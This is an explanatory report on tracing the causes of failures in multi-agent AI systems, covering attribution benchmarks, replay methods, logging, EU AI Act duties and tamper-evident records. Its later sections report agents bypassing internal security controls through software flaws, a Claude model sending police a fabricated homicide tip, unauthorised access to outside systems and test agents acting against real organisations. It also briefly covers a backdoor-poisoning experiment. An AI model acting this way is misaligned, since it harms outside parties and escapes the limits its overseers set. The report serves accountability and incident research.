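An operator has to decide what to change before restarting a system, and a court has to decide who pays. ENTSO-E could leave liability for the Iberian blackout to national authorities, but those authorities must eventually settle it. A fuller account of a failure is not always more useful. Ale and Slater (2023) warn in *Complexity for complexity* that more advanced models of complex systems may be harder for decision-makers to apply. A report that lists forty interacting factors without ranking them could leave an operator no better informed than one that attributes the failure to a single valve.

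Engineers can often avoid arguing over the true cause by comparing what different changes would have achieved. This comparison is simple for the 120 batteries, which start from a deviation of 0.1.

| Change | Size of the deviation after ten steps |
|---|---|
| none | 2.9 |
| remove one battery | 2.5 |
| all batteries skip one step | 2.1 |
| remove 20 batteries | 0.1 |
| remove 30 batteries | 0.01 |
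| halve the correction k | practically zero |
| batteries take turns, each with a fresh reading | practically zero (after ten rounds) |

This ranking doesn't single out any battery's owner, and it puts the two design changes at the bottom of the table, where the deviation is smallest. People can also use it without agreeing on the definition of a cause. An engineer would still have to weigh the drawbacks, since a lone battery with half the correction takes about twice as long to remove a disturbance. Halving k might also be only a temporary solution, because it works only while the grid has fewer than 200 batteries. Taking turns has no such limit in this simple model, though a round with many batteries might take too long on a real grid.

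Cook would object that the exact combination of faults behind an accident is unlikely to recur, and that remedies aimed at it usually make the system more complex. This is a strong objection to adding a new alarm for every fault in the report. It is weaker against a change such as a smaller k, which adds no parts and protects against any disturbance. A ranking of causes is only as reliable as the model used to produce it. Economists cannot rerun 6 May 2010 without the large sale of futures, so when they rank the causes of the flash crash, they are comparing models of the market.

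### What learning systems add

Many AI systems make even a simple comparison difficult because they can produce different results on the same task. Language models, for example, usually choose their words partly at random. If an engineer corrects an instruction, reruns the task and gets a success, the original instruction might also have succeeded on a second attempt. Engineers therefore have to compare many runs. Suppose 30 runs in 100 fail with the original instruction and 10 in 100 fail with the corrected one. At most 10 of the 30 failures would have happened anyway, so the correction would have prevented at least 20. That may be enough to justify the correction, but it doesn't establish whether the original instruction caused a particular failure that hurt someone. Theorists have begun to address this problem. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*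 (2026) cites recent work by Beckers that extends the definition of actual cause to models in which the same conditions can have different results.

Chaotic learning has the opposite effect from overdetermination, because almost any small change might have prevented a particular failure. The but-for test would then count the hour when one car charged three weeks earlier as a cause of tonight's overload, along with countless other details that nobody could have used to prevent it.

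The system may also have changed by the time investigators test it. Agents that learn while in use will have kept learning, and suppliers could replace a model more than once during an inquiry as long as the Iberian one. An investigator who tests the current version may be testing a system that would not have failed, or would have failed differently.

Some causes occurred before the system was switched on. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the German-speaking backdoor, the number lists for Michael and the clean lists were both but-for causes, since neither produced the backdoor alone. But probably no single list among the 5,000 for Michael was decisive. A developer who wanted to check directly whether some of the data mattered would have to train the model again without it. That is easy with a small research model but very expensive with a leading one, and because training varies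 randomly, one repetition might not be enough to tell.

All the formal definitions also assume that the analyst has the right equations. Chockler and Halpern state that their measure of responsibility assumes all the relevant facts and how the world works are known. Investigators of the flash crash could write down the rule that the selling program followed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes such a program, which carries out a strategy people defined in advance, from an agent, which works out what to do while it runs. No one wrote the rule that led to an agent's harmful action. The agent's developer can list every number in the underlying network, but seldom knows which combinations correspond to anything an investigator could ask about, such as a belief that the power was off.

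With human operators, investigators can ask why an action seemed reasonable at the time. Hochstein doubts that this kind of understanding extends to AI agents, which can pursue a goal in ways no colleague would. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security controls and complete their work. If agents have made an incident worse by trying to repair it, a person has to separate the original fault from the effects of the repairs, perhaps while the agents are still making more repairs.

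## How well can today's methods trace failures among AI agents?

Tracing a failure among several agents by hand is slow. The experts who marked 289 failed runs for In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes for each of the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps. A company whose agents complete thousands of runs a day can't pay people to read them all, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. These methods use the execution trace, an ordered record of what each agent received, produced and did, although many traces omit what the agents received.

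### One failed run, several answers

Most researchers look for the decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it with a thought experiment. The analyst takes each step of the failed run in turn, imagines that the agent had acted correctly there, and lets the rest of the run unfold from that point. Then

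decisive error = the earliest step whose correction turns the failed run into a success,

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Suppose five agents have to work out how much diesel a hospital needs to run its backup generator at full load for 48 hours. The manual lists 110 litres an hour at full load and 60 at half load, so the right answer is 5,280 litres.

| Step | Agent | Action |
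|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | asks for the hourly fuel use, the total for 48 hours and a check against the manual |
| 2 | Reader | reads the wrong line of the manual and reports 60 litres an hour |
| 3 | Calculator | multiplies 60 by 48 and gets 2,880 |
| 4 | Checker | approves the figure without opening the manual |
| 5 | Writer | recommends an order of 2,880 litres |

The generator would stop after about 26 hours. The failure becomes visible at step 5, but the Writer only passed on a number, and the Calculator's arithmetic was right. Correcting either the Reader at step 2 or the Checker at step 4 would have prevented the failure. The Reader's step came first, so the Reader made the decisive error.

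*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that blames the Checker instead. The rule picks the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. The run could still recover until the Checker's step, because the Checker was supposed to compare the figure with the manual. The TRAIL benchmark marks every error in a run, according to *DCFA* (2026), which here would mean both steps 2 and 4. An analyst who thinks the Planner should have written "at full load" in its instructions might pick step 1.

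These answers suggest different repairs. A better Reader would avoid this particular mistake, while a better Checker would also catch mistakes by other agents.

A second error can move the decisive error or remove it. Suppose the Calculator had multiplied by 24 hours instead of 48, and would do so again. Correcting the Reader alone would now give 2,640 litres, and correcting the Calculator alone would give 2,880, both far too little. Only a Checker that caught both mistakes could make the run succeed, so the decisive error would be at step 4. In a team with no Checker, no single correction would work, so the run would have no decisive error. This is the same overdetermination that makes the but-for test fail.

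### The first benchmarks

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), one of two papers from 2025 that shaped this field, introduced MAST, a taxonomy of failures. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that MAST contains 14 failure modes derived from 150 traces. Finding one of these modes in a trace doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Cemri and colleagues found that verification failures were frequent even in successful runs. For example, a Checker that never opens the manual does no harm if the Reader's figure is right.

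The second paper, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs on research and web tasks. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, produced 58 of the runs, and CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced the other 126.

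The early results were poor. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, a language model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 48 per cent of the hand-designed teams' runs but the right step in only 5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random guessing. For the automatically assembled teams, it named the right step in 16 per cent of runs, slightly below the 19 per cent for random guessing, which is more accurate here because the runs are shorter.

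### What full records and re-running add

Who&When records what the agents produced but leaves out the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 per cent of its cases, a developer could not reliably identify the source of the failure from the outputs alone. In the hospital example, an investigator who saw only the Reader's answer could not tell whether the Reader had misread the manual or had received only the half-load page.

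Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three agent systems, with the inputs, tool calls and settings for each. Their standard method is an agent that can browse the trace and inspect individual steps. With full records, it identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9 per cent of cases and the step responsible in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and background information about the system, its step accuracy fell to about 17 per cent.

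Re-running the system helped a little more. The method selected up to three suspect steps, restarted the system, altered the input at each suspect step to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy to 33.3 per cent, a gain of about seven cases in 220. The method never ran the task to the end, so it tested whether the agents' behaviour improved after the change, not whether the task would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose the short window because random variation builds up over longer ones.

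These figures also depend on the method being given the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests, which an investigator may not have. Without this information, step accuracy was 26.1 per cent from the trace alone and 27.6 per cent with re-running. The method was also worse at finding early errors, which is a problem because a bad plan can do damage long before anything looks wrong. In Magentic-One's runs, it found 52 per cent of the decisive errors in the last third of the run but only 8 per cent of those in the first third.

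### Following an error through the run

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, is designed to separate an error from its consequences. It first finds the step where the failure became visible. A language model then turns the log into a graph showing which earlier steps each step took information from. EMFA follows these links backwards from the final step, then forwards again, marking where an error entered, where an agent only passed it on, and where an agent corrected it. In the hospital run, it should trace the 2,880 litres back through the Calculator to the Reader and mark the Calculator as having only passed the error on.

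A separate search looks for loops, in which agents repeat the same thing without progress. Each search proposes at most two possible causes. The language model then judges which correction would have prevented the failure by reasoning about the log, without re-running anything.

EMFA found the right step in 32.8 per cent of runs by hand-designed teams and 50.0 per cent of runs by automatically assembled teams. Both were the best results in Liao and colleagues' comparison, although the lead on hand-designed teams was two runs out of 58. Without the search for loops, accuracy on automatically assembled teams fell to 33.3 per cent. EMFA also has built-in rules for dividing responsibility, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out, so part of its score may come from sharing the annotators' conventions.

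With no special method, newer models do about as well as EMFA, whose best results used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted several 2026 models with Who&When logs. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4 per cent of runs by automatically assembled teams, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 per cent of runs by hand-designed teams.

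| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | random guess | 12% | 4% | Liao and colleagues |
| | whole log, one prompt | 48% | 5% | Liao and colleagues |
| | EMFA | 74% | 33% | Liao and colleagues |
| | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt only | 79% | 39% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, assembled teams | random guess | 29% | 19% | Liao and colleagues |
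| | whole log, one prompt | 60% | 16% | Liao and colleagues |
| | EMFA | 67% | 50% | Liao and colleagues |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompt only | 65% | 52% | Zheng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | outputs only | 54% | 17% | Chen and colleagues |
| | full records | 66% | 30% | Chen and colleagues |
| | full records and re-running | 67% | 33% | Chen and colleagues |

The newer models' small lead over EMFA may be luck. Zheng and colleagues' percentages fit samples of only 63 and 28 runs, so Opus 4.8 probably got 11 of 28 runs right, which is compatible with a true rate of about 24 to 58 per cent. Their comparison also did not include Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest models may do better.

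Explaining a failure also requires reconstructing how the error spread, which seems to be harder than finding its source. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 270 real failures of single agents that operated a computer screen or acted in a simulated physical world. No combination of model and tools scored above 41.1 out of 100 for locating the source, even with partial credit for near misses. The best overall combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the trace, scored 85 out of 100 for whether the evidence supported its account of the spread, but only 15 for identifying the right events and 3 for connecting them correctly. An investigator could easily accept such an account because each link looks well supported.

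A correct diagnosis also does not guarantee a repair. When Zhao and colleagues gave five models the reference diagnosis for each failure, the models recovered on average about 31 per cent of the time with a basic diagnosis and 32 per cent with a detailed one.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Because expert labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, some researchers create failures deliberately. Jiale Liu and colleagues published 12,326 such failures in Who&When Pro (2026). *ReCast* (2026) explains that Liu's team inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. The team therefore knows from an experiment, not just from reading the log, that the inserted error caused the failure.

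Inserting an error can leave traces that reveal its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7 per cent of the time, regardless of what the text contains, whereas GPT-4.1 read the runs and found it 58.8 per cent of the time.

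Xu and Gao then trained small models on the benchmark's labels. The models scored nearly 100 per cent, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

Natural failures offer fewer such clues. AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes natural failures with inserted ones. On the inserted failures, a simple classifier that read only the words of the current turn scored 66 per cent, against 48 per cent for GPT-4.1. On the natural failures, the classifier scored 20 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 55 per cent. The two tied overall only because of the proportions of each kind in the benchmark.

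The scoring rule can also mislead. In the Aegis benchmark, the task is to identify the set of faulty agents in a conversation. With partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct sets, blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7.

These findings are a reason to be careful with small, specialised models, even though some have done very well. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a small model and its supporting software together. It beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 points at naming the responsible agent in TraceElephant. In *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, Li, Bei and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on Aegis, where it scored 74 for naming agents and OpenAI's o3 scored 40. On Who&When, which the network had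 not trained on, it scored 38 and o3 scored 53. An operator's own agents would also be unfamiliar to such a network, so the operator would have to test it on failures from their own system before relying on it.

The same caution applies to a result from Zheng and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to find the decisive step from the internal activity of small language models. The classifiers were right much more often than the models' own answers. With one version of Alibaba's Qwen, the classifiers found the step in 48 per cent of the automatically assembled teams' runs, compared with 14 per cent for the model's answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' internal activity contains information about the error that is missing from their answers. That may be right, but the classifiers were trained on the benchmark's labels, so they could also have learned where its annotators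 tend to place the blame.

### Is there only one right answer?

Most of these scores are based on the assumption that each failure has one true culprit, which In and colleagues dispute. Their three experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. Of the steps blamed by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were blamed by all three, and 56.1 per cent were blamed by just one. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per failure will mark a model wrong for giving an answer that another competent expert would have given.

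Their own benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps all the experts' answers and ranks the steps of each run by how many experts blamed them. Researchers then question a model several times, rank the steps by how often it blamed them, and score how well the two rankings match from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by hand-designed teams and 0.79 on runs by automatically assembled teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combinations of models from different developers scored up to 0.50 and 0.82. In and colleagues conclude that models can attribute failures, and that they looked incapable on earlier benchmarks because those allowed only one cause per failure.

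This disagreement probably explains some of the low scores, but not all. Scoring a ranking gives partial agreement some credit, so 0.79 on this scale is not comparable with an accuracy of 50 per cent. Even allowing for disagreement, the models were far from matching the experts on the longer runs. Some of the disagreement may also be oversight, because experts left an error unmarked whether they missed it or considered it harmless.

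Agreement among experts also depends on their instructions. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on what the agents ought to have done. Chen and colleagues' annotators followed a fixed rule and agreed fairly well even before they discussed the cases, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A fixed rule makes labels more consistent, but consistency doesn't prove that the chosen step is the best one to repair. A ranked list that includes both the Reader and the Checker would be more useful to the hospital's engineers than either name alone.

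### Faults between the agents

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that sometimes no agent is to blame for a failure. It cites a classification of 41 failure modes that sorts them by the connection where the fault starts and by the component whose owner has to repair it.

Software developers' records support this view. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, analysed a sample of 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them into 34 types. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0 per cent) and changes in outside software that the project relied on (21.9 per cent). A format mismatch is a fault in the connection between two parts, and each part may work perfectly when connected to something else. Most of the 145 developers who reviewed the taxonomy said it covered the faults they had met, though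 some wanted more on coordination between agents. The sample may well contain too few coordination failures, because it includes only problems that somebody diagnosed and fixed.

Damage can also build up over many runs. In ChainSWE, a test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, coding agents repair one bug after another in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when each repair began from a clean copy, but only 36.5 per cent when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp attribute 48 per cent of the later failures to this inheritance. A method that looked for the decisive step only in the last run would miss causes in earlier runs.

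### Replay as a test of causes

ChainSWE could identify this cause because it changed one condition and ran the agents again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every claim about why an agent failed to be supported by such an experiment, or by a method that such experiments have shown to be accurate. The investigator restores the system to its state partway through the run, changes only the proposed cause, and lets the agent continue. In the hospital example, the investigator would restore the run just after step 2, replace 60 with 110 in the Reader's message, and check whether the order comes out right.

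Few researchers test a suspected step by correcting it and continuing the run from there. AgentLocate, a 2026 method, defines the decisive step by what would happen after a correction, but has a model estimate that from the log. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI reviewers go through 41 papers on agent failures, one reviewer found a single paper that restored a working system mid-run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

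Replay can uncover causes that a label on a step cannot express. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from models' reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The rate at which the models openly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 points. If the Calculator doubted a figure it had produced, an engineer might get better results by having it review the figure as somebody else's work.

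However, a replay is only as accurate as the restored copy it starts from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. In one version of the experiment, all five restored copies of each state behaved identically. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

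An investigator who only compared the copies with one another would have trusted them. How much this matters for real attributions is unknown, because the experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the differences never changed the final result. Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model that runs on the supplier's computers. In that case, the investigator has to compare many runs with and without the change.

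### Would these methods work on a grid or a market?

The failures in these benchmarks are mostly wrong answers to research questions, faulty code, lost text games and unfinished computer tasks. *CatchBench* (2026) lists two more collections of about 200 failures each, which cover household simulations, online shopping and general computer use. Almost all of these tasks have a clear test of success, and the environment usually doesn't change while an agent is choosing its next action.

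Liao, Chen, In and their colleagues all state that exactly one agent acts at each step. On a grid, hundreds of devices can act in the same second, so "the earliest step" may have no clear meaning, or may depend on which device's clock ran fast. The AWS outage falls between these two cases. A good method might detect that the slow Enactor never repeated its check, but only if the trace recorded the exact order in which the two Enactors changed the directory.

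Some researchers no longer assume that each failure has a single culprit. Aegis allows several faulty agents, and *ASCon* (2026) defines the task so that each faulty agent can have several faulty steps. But both still assume that at least one agent was at fault. None of the benchmarks described here includes agents that act simultaneously or failures in which every step was correct, and no other benchmark seems to either.

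Every failure in these benchmarks contains a fault, which is a serious gap for critical applications. When 120 sound batteries destabilise the imaginary grid, correcting any one action changes nothing, because every action already met its specification. The failure therefore has no decisive error under the usual definition. A method that must always return an agent and a step will still return a battery, and the benchmark scores cannot show how often this would happen.

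For now, operators can use these methods to decide which part of a long trace to read first. When only one agent acts at a time and the records are complete, the methods identify the right agent in roughly two-thirds of cases and the right step in about a third to a half. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* allows automatic labels for minor, temporary failures, but calls for a named person to decide when the label would change the repair or make an organisation responsible.

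Simulations could supply the missing test cases. On the imaginary grid, 99 sound batteries are stable because their corrections add up to 1.98 times the deviation, just under the limit of 2. If one of them develops a fault and corrects 10 per cent of the deviation instead of 2 per cent, the total becomes 98 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 2.06, the disturbance grows, and a good method should identify the faulty battery. With 103 sound batteries, the total is also 2.06 (103 × 0.02) and the disturbance grows at the same rate, but a good method should find that no battery was at fault. The record of the grid's frequency would be identical in the two cases, so an investigator would need records from the individual batteries to tell which had happened.

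## What is recorded when AI is in use, and who can examine it?

An investigator who wanted records from all 103 batteries might have to approach 103 households and several manufacturers, some of which may have stored nothing. Aviation has a better arrangement. Every airliner carries a flight data recorder, which holds at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed and altitude, and a cockpit sound recorder. After a crash, a public agency independent of the airline and the manufacturer takes charge of both recorders. Under international rules, the agency's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and it leaves blame to the courts.

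Recordings can help investigators reconstruct a failure even when it arises between machines with different owners. On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Both had working collision-avoidance devices, which issued coordinated instructions for the jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. But a controller on the ground, who could not see those instructions, had just told the jet's crew to descend, and they did. German investigators could reconstruct this because they had recordings from both aircraft and the ground and could put them on one timeline.

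### What an AI recorder would hold

AI agents have no standard equivalent. Past failures suggest what one would need to contain.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | whether tests on today's model apply to the one that failed |
| Inputs, including instructions and documents | whether an agent misread a manual or received the wrong page |
| Tool calls and their results | what the agent did, as opposed to what it reported doing |
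| State of the environment | which files, prices or sensor readings the agent was responding to |
| Messages between agents, as sent and as received | whether a message was lost, late or altered |
| Synchronised times | which of two actions came first |
| Human interventions | who approved, changed or stopped an action |

Experiments have shown that failure attribution is less accurate when the inputs are missing. Accurate timestamps matter most when events are close together. If two clocks may each be wrong by half a second, investigators cannot use their records to determine the order of events less than a second apart. Two of the large losses in the Iberian blackout were about a second apart.

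Agents can influence each other through their environment without exchanging a message, so the state of the environment is easy to overlook. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested a real mailing list. Other agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it, although people kept telling them there was no list. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the mistake.

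### The costs of keeping everything

Text takes up little storage if engineers avoid saving the same content repeatedly. At each step, an agent's software usually sends the model the whole conversation so far. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 4 kilobytes, the new text comes to 400 kilobytes, but saving every input in full takes about 20 megabytes. Over six months, a company with a million runs a day would accumulate about 73 terabytes by saving only the new text, or 3,700 by saving every input in full.

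Video and copies of the environment take up far more space, so an operator may prefer to save them only around a crash or an alarm. This works better for component failures than for systemic ones. A recorder that kept only the seconds around a collision would have recorded very little about the hundreds of Waymo cars that stopped and waited.

Full records also contain patients' details and customers' messages. EU data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but an investigator may not know for months which data mattered. Reid and colleagues recommend letting agents work with placeholders, such as a customer number, while separate software holds the real values. They propose this to stop leaks between agents, but it would also keep many names out of the logs. An investigator reading those logs would not be able to see an error in a hidden value,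 such as a wrong date of birth.

Trade secrecy is another obstacle. Suppliers keep their models and hidden instructions secret, and operators do the same with their prices. Waymo at first called the number of stalled cars confidential. An official investigator could examine this material in private, as air accident agencies do, but only if the law gives someone that job.

### What the law requires

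The EU's AI Act has broad rules on logging, but they do not apply yet. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, high-risk systems include AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water.

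An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards were delayed. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for this group and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so companies still have no finished European standard for what a log should contain.

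Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is generally 15 days, but it is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Until it has told the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but because it covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical force until the rules that define them also apply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

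The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning and accountability as the aims of incident reporting. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft and says it covers how to assess whether an AI system caused an incident. Causation will be difficult to assess in systemic failures. The Act covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly, but if devices from 120 battery makers together amplified a grid disturbance, each maker could truthfully say that the disturbance would have grown without its device. The Act also counts a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible". A blackout that engineers repair overnight might not qualify unless it also caused serious harm to people, property or the environment.

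In the United States and the United Kingdom, the rules depend on the sector. US makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days, while British rules have allowed 15 days for serious incidents since June 2025. In 2021, the US road safety regulator began requiring reports of crashes involving automated driving systems, but this requirement does not cover a car that stalls at a dark junction without crashing. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is closer to the aviation model because it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government did not expect to bring the whole Act into force before 2027.

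Each of these rules covers a single AI system, device or vehicle, and none requires different owners to keep joint records of how their systems interacted. Older rules for markets and grids come closer. After the flash crash, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows each order from firm to firm until someone executes or cancels it. It has cost well over $100 million a year to run, and in 2025, after objections about privacy, the SEC let firms stop reporting individual customers' names and addresses. US grid rules require the owners of selected substations and power plants to record disturbances with closely synchronised clocks. The records kept under these market and grid rules would not show why an AI agent placed an order or changed a setting, and the grid rules do not cover home batteries.

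### How access shrinks as owners multiply

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a failure that several parties would have to explain. A company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. During that time, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000.

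If the buyer and the seller were two departments of one company, its staff could collect the permission records and both agents' logs and put the events in order. Reid and colleagues consider attribution workable under such singular governance. It can still go wrong if the logs have gaps, or if the decisive step is hard to find in complete logs. Better records help with both problems, but they don't help when no single action was decisive, as with the 120 batteries. If several people share one account, staff may also be able to identify the responsible agent but not the person it was acting for.

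In a marketplace with agreed rules, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance, the buyer has the permission records, the seller has its own agent's log, and the marketplace may have only a record of the final transaction. Each company can read its own records but cannot connect them to the others. The report calls this a "broken attribution chain". The participants can prevent it by agreeing on shared identities and a shared log, but they must do so before anything fails.

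On the open internet, the buyer may not know who the seller is. The seller's agent might run on a private computer that keeps no log, and the agent could return the next day under another name. No authority covers all the agents, and a court can order someone to produce records only if it knows who that person is.

A company can move from the first situation to the third without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers becomes a system with several owners as soon as one customer uses an agent. A hospital that believes it controls every agent in its booking system may therefore have only part of the evidence when a booking goes wrong.

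### Agent identifiers and shared traces

An agent identifier is a lasting label that links an agent's actions to a responsible person or company. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy its own identifier, since copies of the same model would otherwise be indistinguishable in a log. The web standard Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically, so that a website can check who operates it. Other proposals use digital credentials that anyone can verify without a central register.

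The technical standards for such credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service, largely solved a similar problem for secure websites by issuing certificates to anyone who controlled a site. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because its issuer cannot reach everyone who might check it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months. An operator who wants to avoid responsibility can also choose not to use a credential.

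To join their logs, two companies need a common label for the task as well as a record of who acted. Ordinary web software can use the Trace Context standard, in which each service passes a random number along with its request and files its own records under that number. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common format for such records, has been extending that format to language models and agents. The method works between companies only if each passes the number on, and Reid and colleagues worry that large suppliers will adopt incompatible standards.

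Each company must also be able to trust that the others have not edited their logs. A common technique is to give every entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1).

H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same code. If the seller later altered entry 40, its fingerprint and all the later ones would change. If the buyer and seller exchange their latest fingerprints every minute, neither can rewrite anything more than a minute old without an investigator noticing, and the exchange doesn't reveal what is in either log. The technique cannot stop a company from recording something false in the first place. Reid and colleagues make the same point about signed records, which prove only that a participant committed itself to an account.

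### Two inquiries from 2026

Two inquiries in 2026 had an easier task than any of this, because each case they describe concerns what a single agent did, and the organisation that ran the agent had the logs.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, such as working around a restriction on data. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing on 18 July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police did not pass the tip on for investigation because it was flagged as spam.

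Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a report on a little-known news site that cites a local television station. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the two-month delay. Anthropic and the police had each held a record of the tip since July, but nobody had read either one. Anthropic's record was complete enough for the company to quote the tip word for word. If the agent had identified itself to the website, the police might have known the same night that the tip came from an AI.

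Records of AI use can be too numerous for people to read in full. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A fourth, from January, was discovered only in August, after staff assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other case as serious. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years, so AI has to do most of the reading, and it may share blind spots with the model under review.

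Outsiders can check only part of this work. Anthropic published one transcript from the earlier incidents, but its October report doesn't name the organisations affected and leaves out details. It did this partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic also notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. These precautions are reasonable, but the company still decided what to search for and what to publish.

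The UK AI Security Institute detected its own incident much faster. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, during a test of models' hacking skills, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. The institute published a first account a week later. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, examined why the model behaved as it did.

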